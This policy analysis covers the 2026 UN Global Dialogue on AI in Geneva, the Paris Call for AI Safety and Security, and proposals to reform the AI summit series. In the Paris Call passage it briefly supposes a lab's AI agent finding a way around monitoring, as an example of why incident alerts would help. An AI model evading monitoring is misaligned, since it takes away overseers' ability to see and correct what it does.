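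The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and brought together several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Nearly twice as many countries took part as had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The South Centre lists four themes that the co-chairs, Estonia and El Salvador, proposed before the meeting.

| Proposed theme of the Dialogue | Closest match in the New Delhi Declaration |
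|---|---|
| AI's social, cultural and economic opportunities and effects | Economic growth and social good |
| Bridging AI divides through skills, access and infrastructure | Access to AI resources, and human capital |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | "Secure and Trusted AI", without "safe" |
| Human rights and human oversight | None |

India and the UN were responding to the same demands, so the overlap does not show that the UN borrowed from New Delhi. The 2025 resolution had already put safety, skills, human rights and open-source software on the Dialogue's agenda. In January 2026 the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, asked for attention to infrastructure, connectivity and skills.

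New Delhi did help the UN in a more practical way, because the Dialogue's organisers held one of their consultations during the summit, when many delegates from poorer countries were already in the city. Parmelin predicted that week that New Delhi's principles would feed into the Geneva meeting, according to *Principles established at India AI Impact Summit provide good guidance* (Agarwal, 2026). It is unclear whether the co-chairs' summary or the panel's first report uses them.

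At the Dialogue, Rösti spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 governments that Switzerland was chairing. He said that AI must be firmly anchored in human rights, and warned of arbitrary surveillance and disinformation. He also said Switzerland wanted the 2027 summit to address developing countries' participation in AI, which is much closer to India's agenda. A Geneva text that covered both human rights and participation would be an improvement on New Delhi's, but Rösti was speaking for a coalition of like-minded governments, and a summit host also has to consider China and the United States.

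### Is safety returning through smaller groups?

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

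The Paris Call covers dangers that the New Delhi Declaration omits, but it is weaker than companies' promises in Seoul, which included holding back models that were too dangerous. A company that signed the Paris Call can decide that outside testing is not appropriate. The alerts look more useful. For example, if one lab discovers its AI agent has found a way around monitoring, a quick warning would let other labs check their own systems. Mathias Cormann of the OECD had proposed something similar at a side event in New Delhi, though there is no evidence that the Paris Call grew out of his idea.

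The Bletchley statement on testing also came from a small group, but India and China signed the wider declaration there. The Paris Call has no wider agreement to accompany it. A small group can agree faster, and the Paris Call included several American labs without the US government, but it does not cover Google or the Chinese developers. Countries without labs have no say in it, and it is unclear whether they would receive the alerts.

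On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Geneva summit, five months before that deadline, could give leaders a chance to settle the outline. But Washington has opposed global governance of AI, and a framework without the United States would leave out the country where most of the leading labs are based.

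Safety is therefore becoming a subject of diplomacy again, but few governments have signed anything new, and those few have promised little.

### Can anyone repair the summit series?

Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* summarises digital policy analyst Marília Maciel's argument that New Delhi added charters, coalitions and platforms to a field that already had too many, while governments neglected what earlier summits had started. Most reform proposals try to solve this problem.

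Velasco and colleagues recommend a small core team that stays on from one summit to the next, while each host appoints the rest of the staff. The team could keep a record of promises and ask for updates. It would need funding, though, and if the money came from a few rich countries, others could reasonably doubt its neutrality. Hosts might also resist, since part of the attraction of hosting is the freedom to shape the event.

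The same study proposes choosing hosts two years ahead, with the previous, current and next hosts planning together. This has partly happened on its own, since the hosts for 2027 and 2028 were both known at the New Delhi summit and Parmelin promised to work with India and the Emirates. This should make planning easier, but it is less likely to produce honest follow-up, because three governments that each want a successful summit have good reason not to ask each other awkward questions.

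Velasco and colleagues also want meetings between summits to track progress. Officials already have the UN Dialogue, AI for Good and meetings of the network of safety institutes to attend, so another meeting would need a clear purpose, and the New Delhi Declaration contains little for it to track.

The proposed separate track on frontier safety would shut out most of the Global South. The Paris Call suggests that the United States and China may stay away from a small group too.

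The South Centre wants Geneva to review all the summits so far and connect their results with the UN's work. It also asks organisers to pay for developing countries to take part, and suggests holding the third Global Dialogue in the Global South. The first two are in Geneva and New York, where travel costs and visas keep many people out. These requests are sensible, and attendance in New Delhi showed that many more people can come when the location suits them. But no one has offered the money, and the United States might not sign a summit's declaration if the summit had closer ties with the UN.

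DFRLab addresses its proposals to the UN Dialogue rather than the summits. It wants measurable indicators, transparency rules, a larger role for unions and rights groups, and a decision on whether global norms should be binding. But governments set up the Dialogue to exchange views, and its co-chairs produce a summary, not rules. Governments would first have to give it more power, which they could do when they review the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement behind the panel and the Dialogue, at the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

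Switzerland could start without waiting for these reforms. Before June, it could publish a list of the New Delhi instruments and company pledges, showing who runs each one and what it has produced. India has the information and could supply most of it, though it might find some entries embarrassing.
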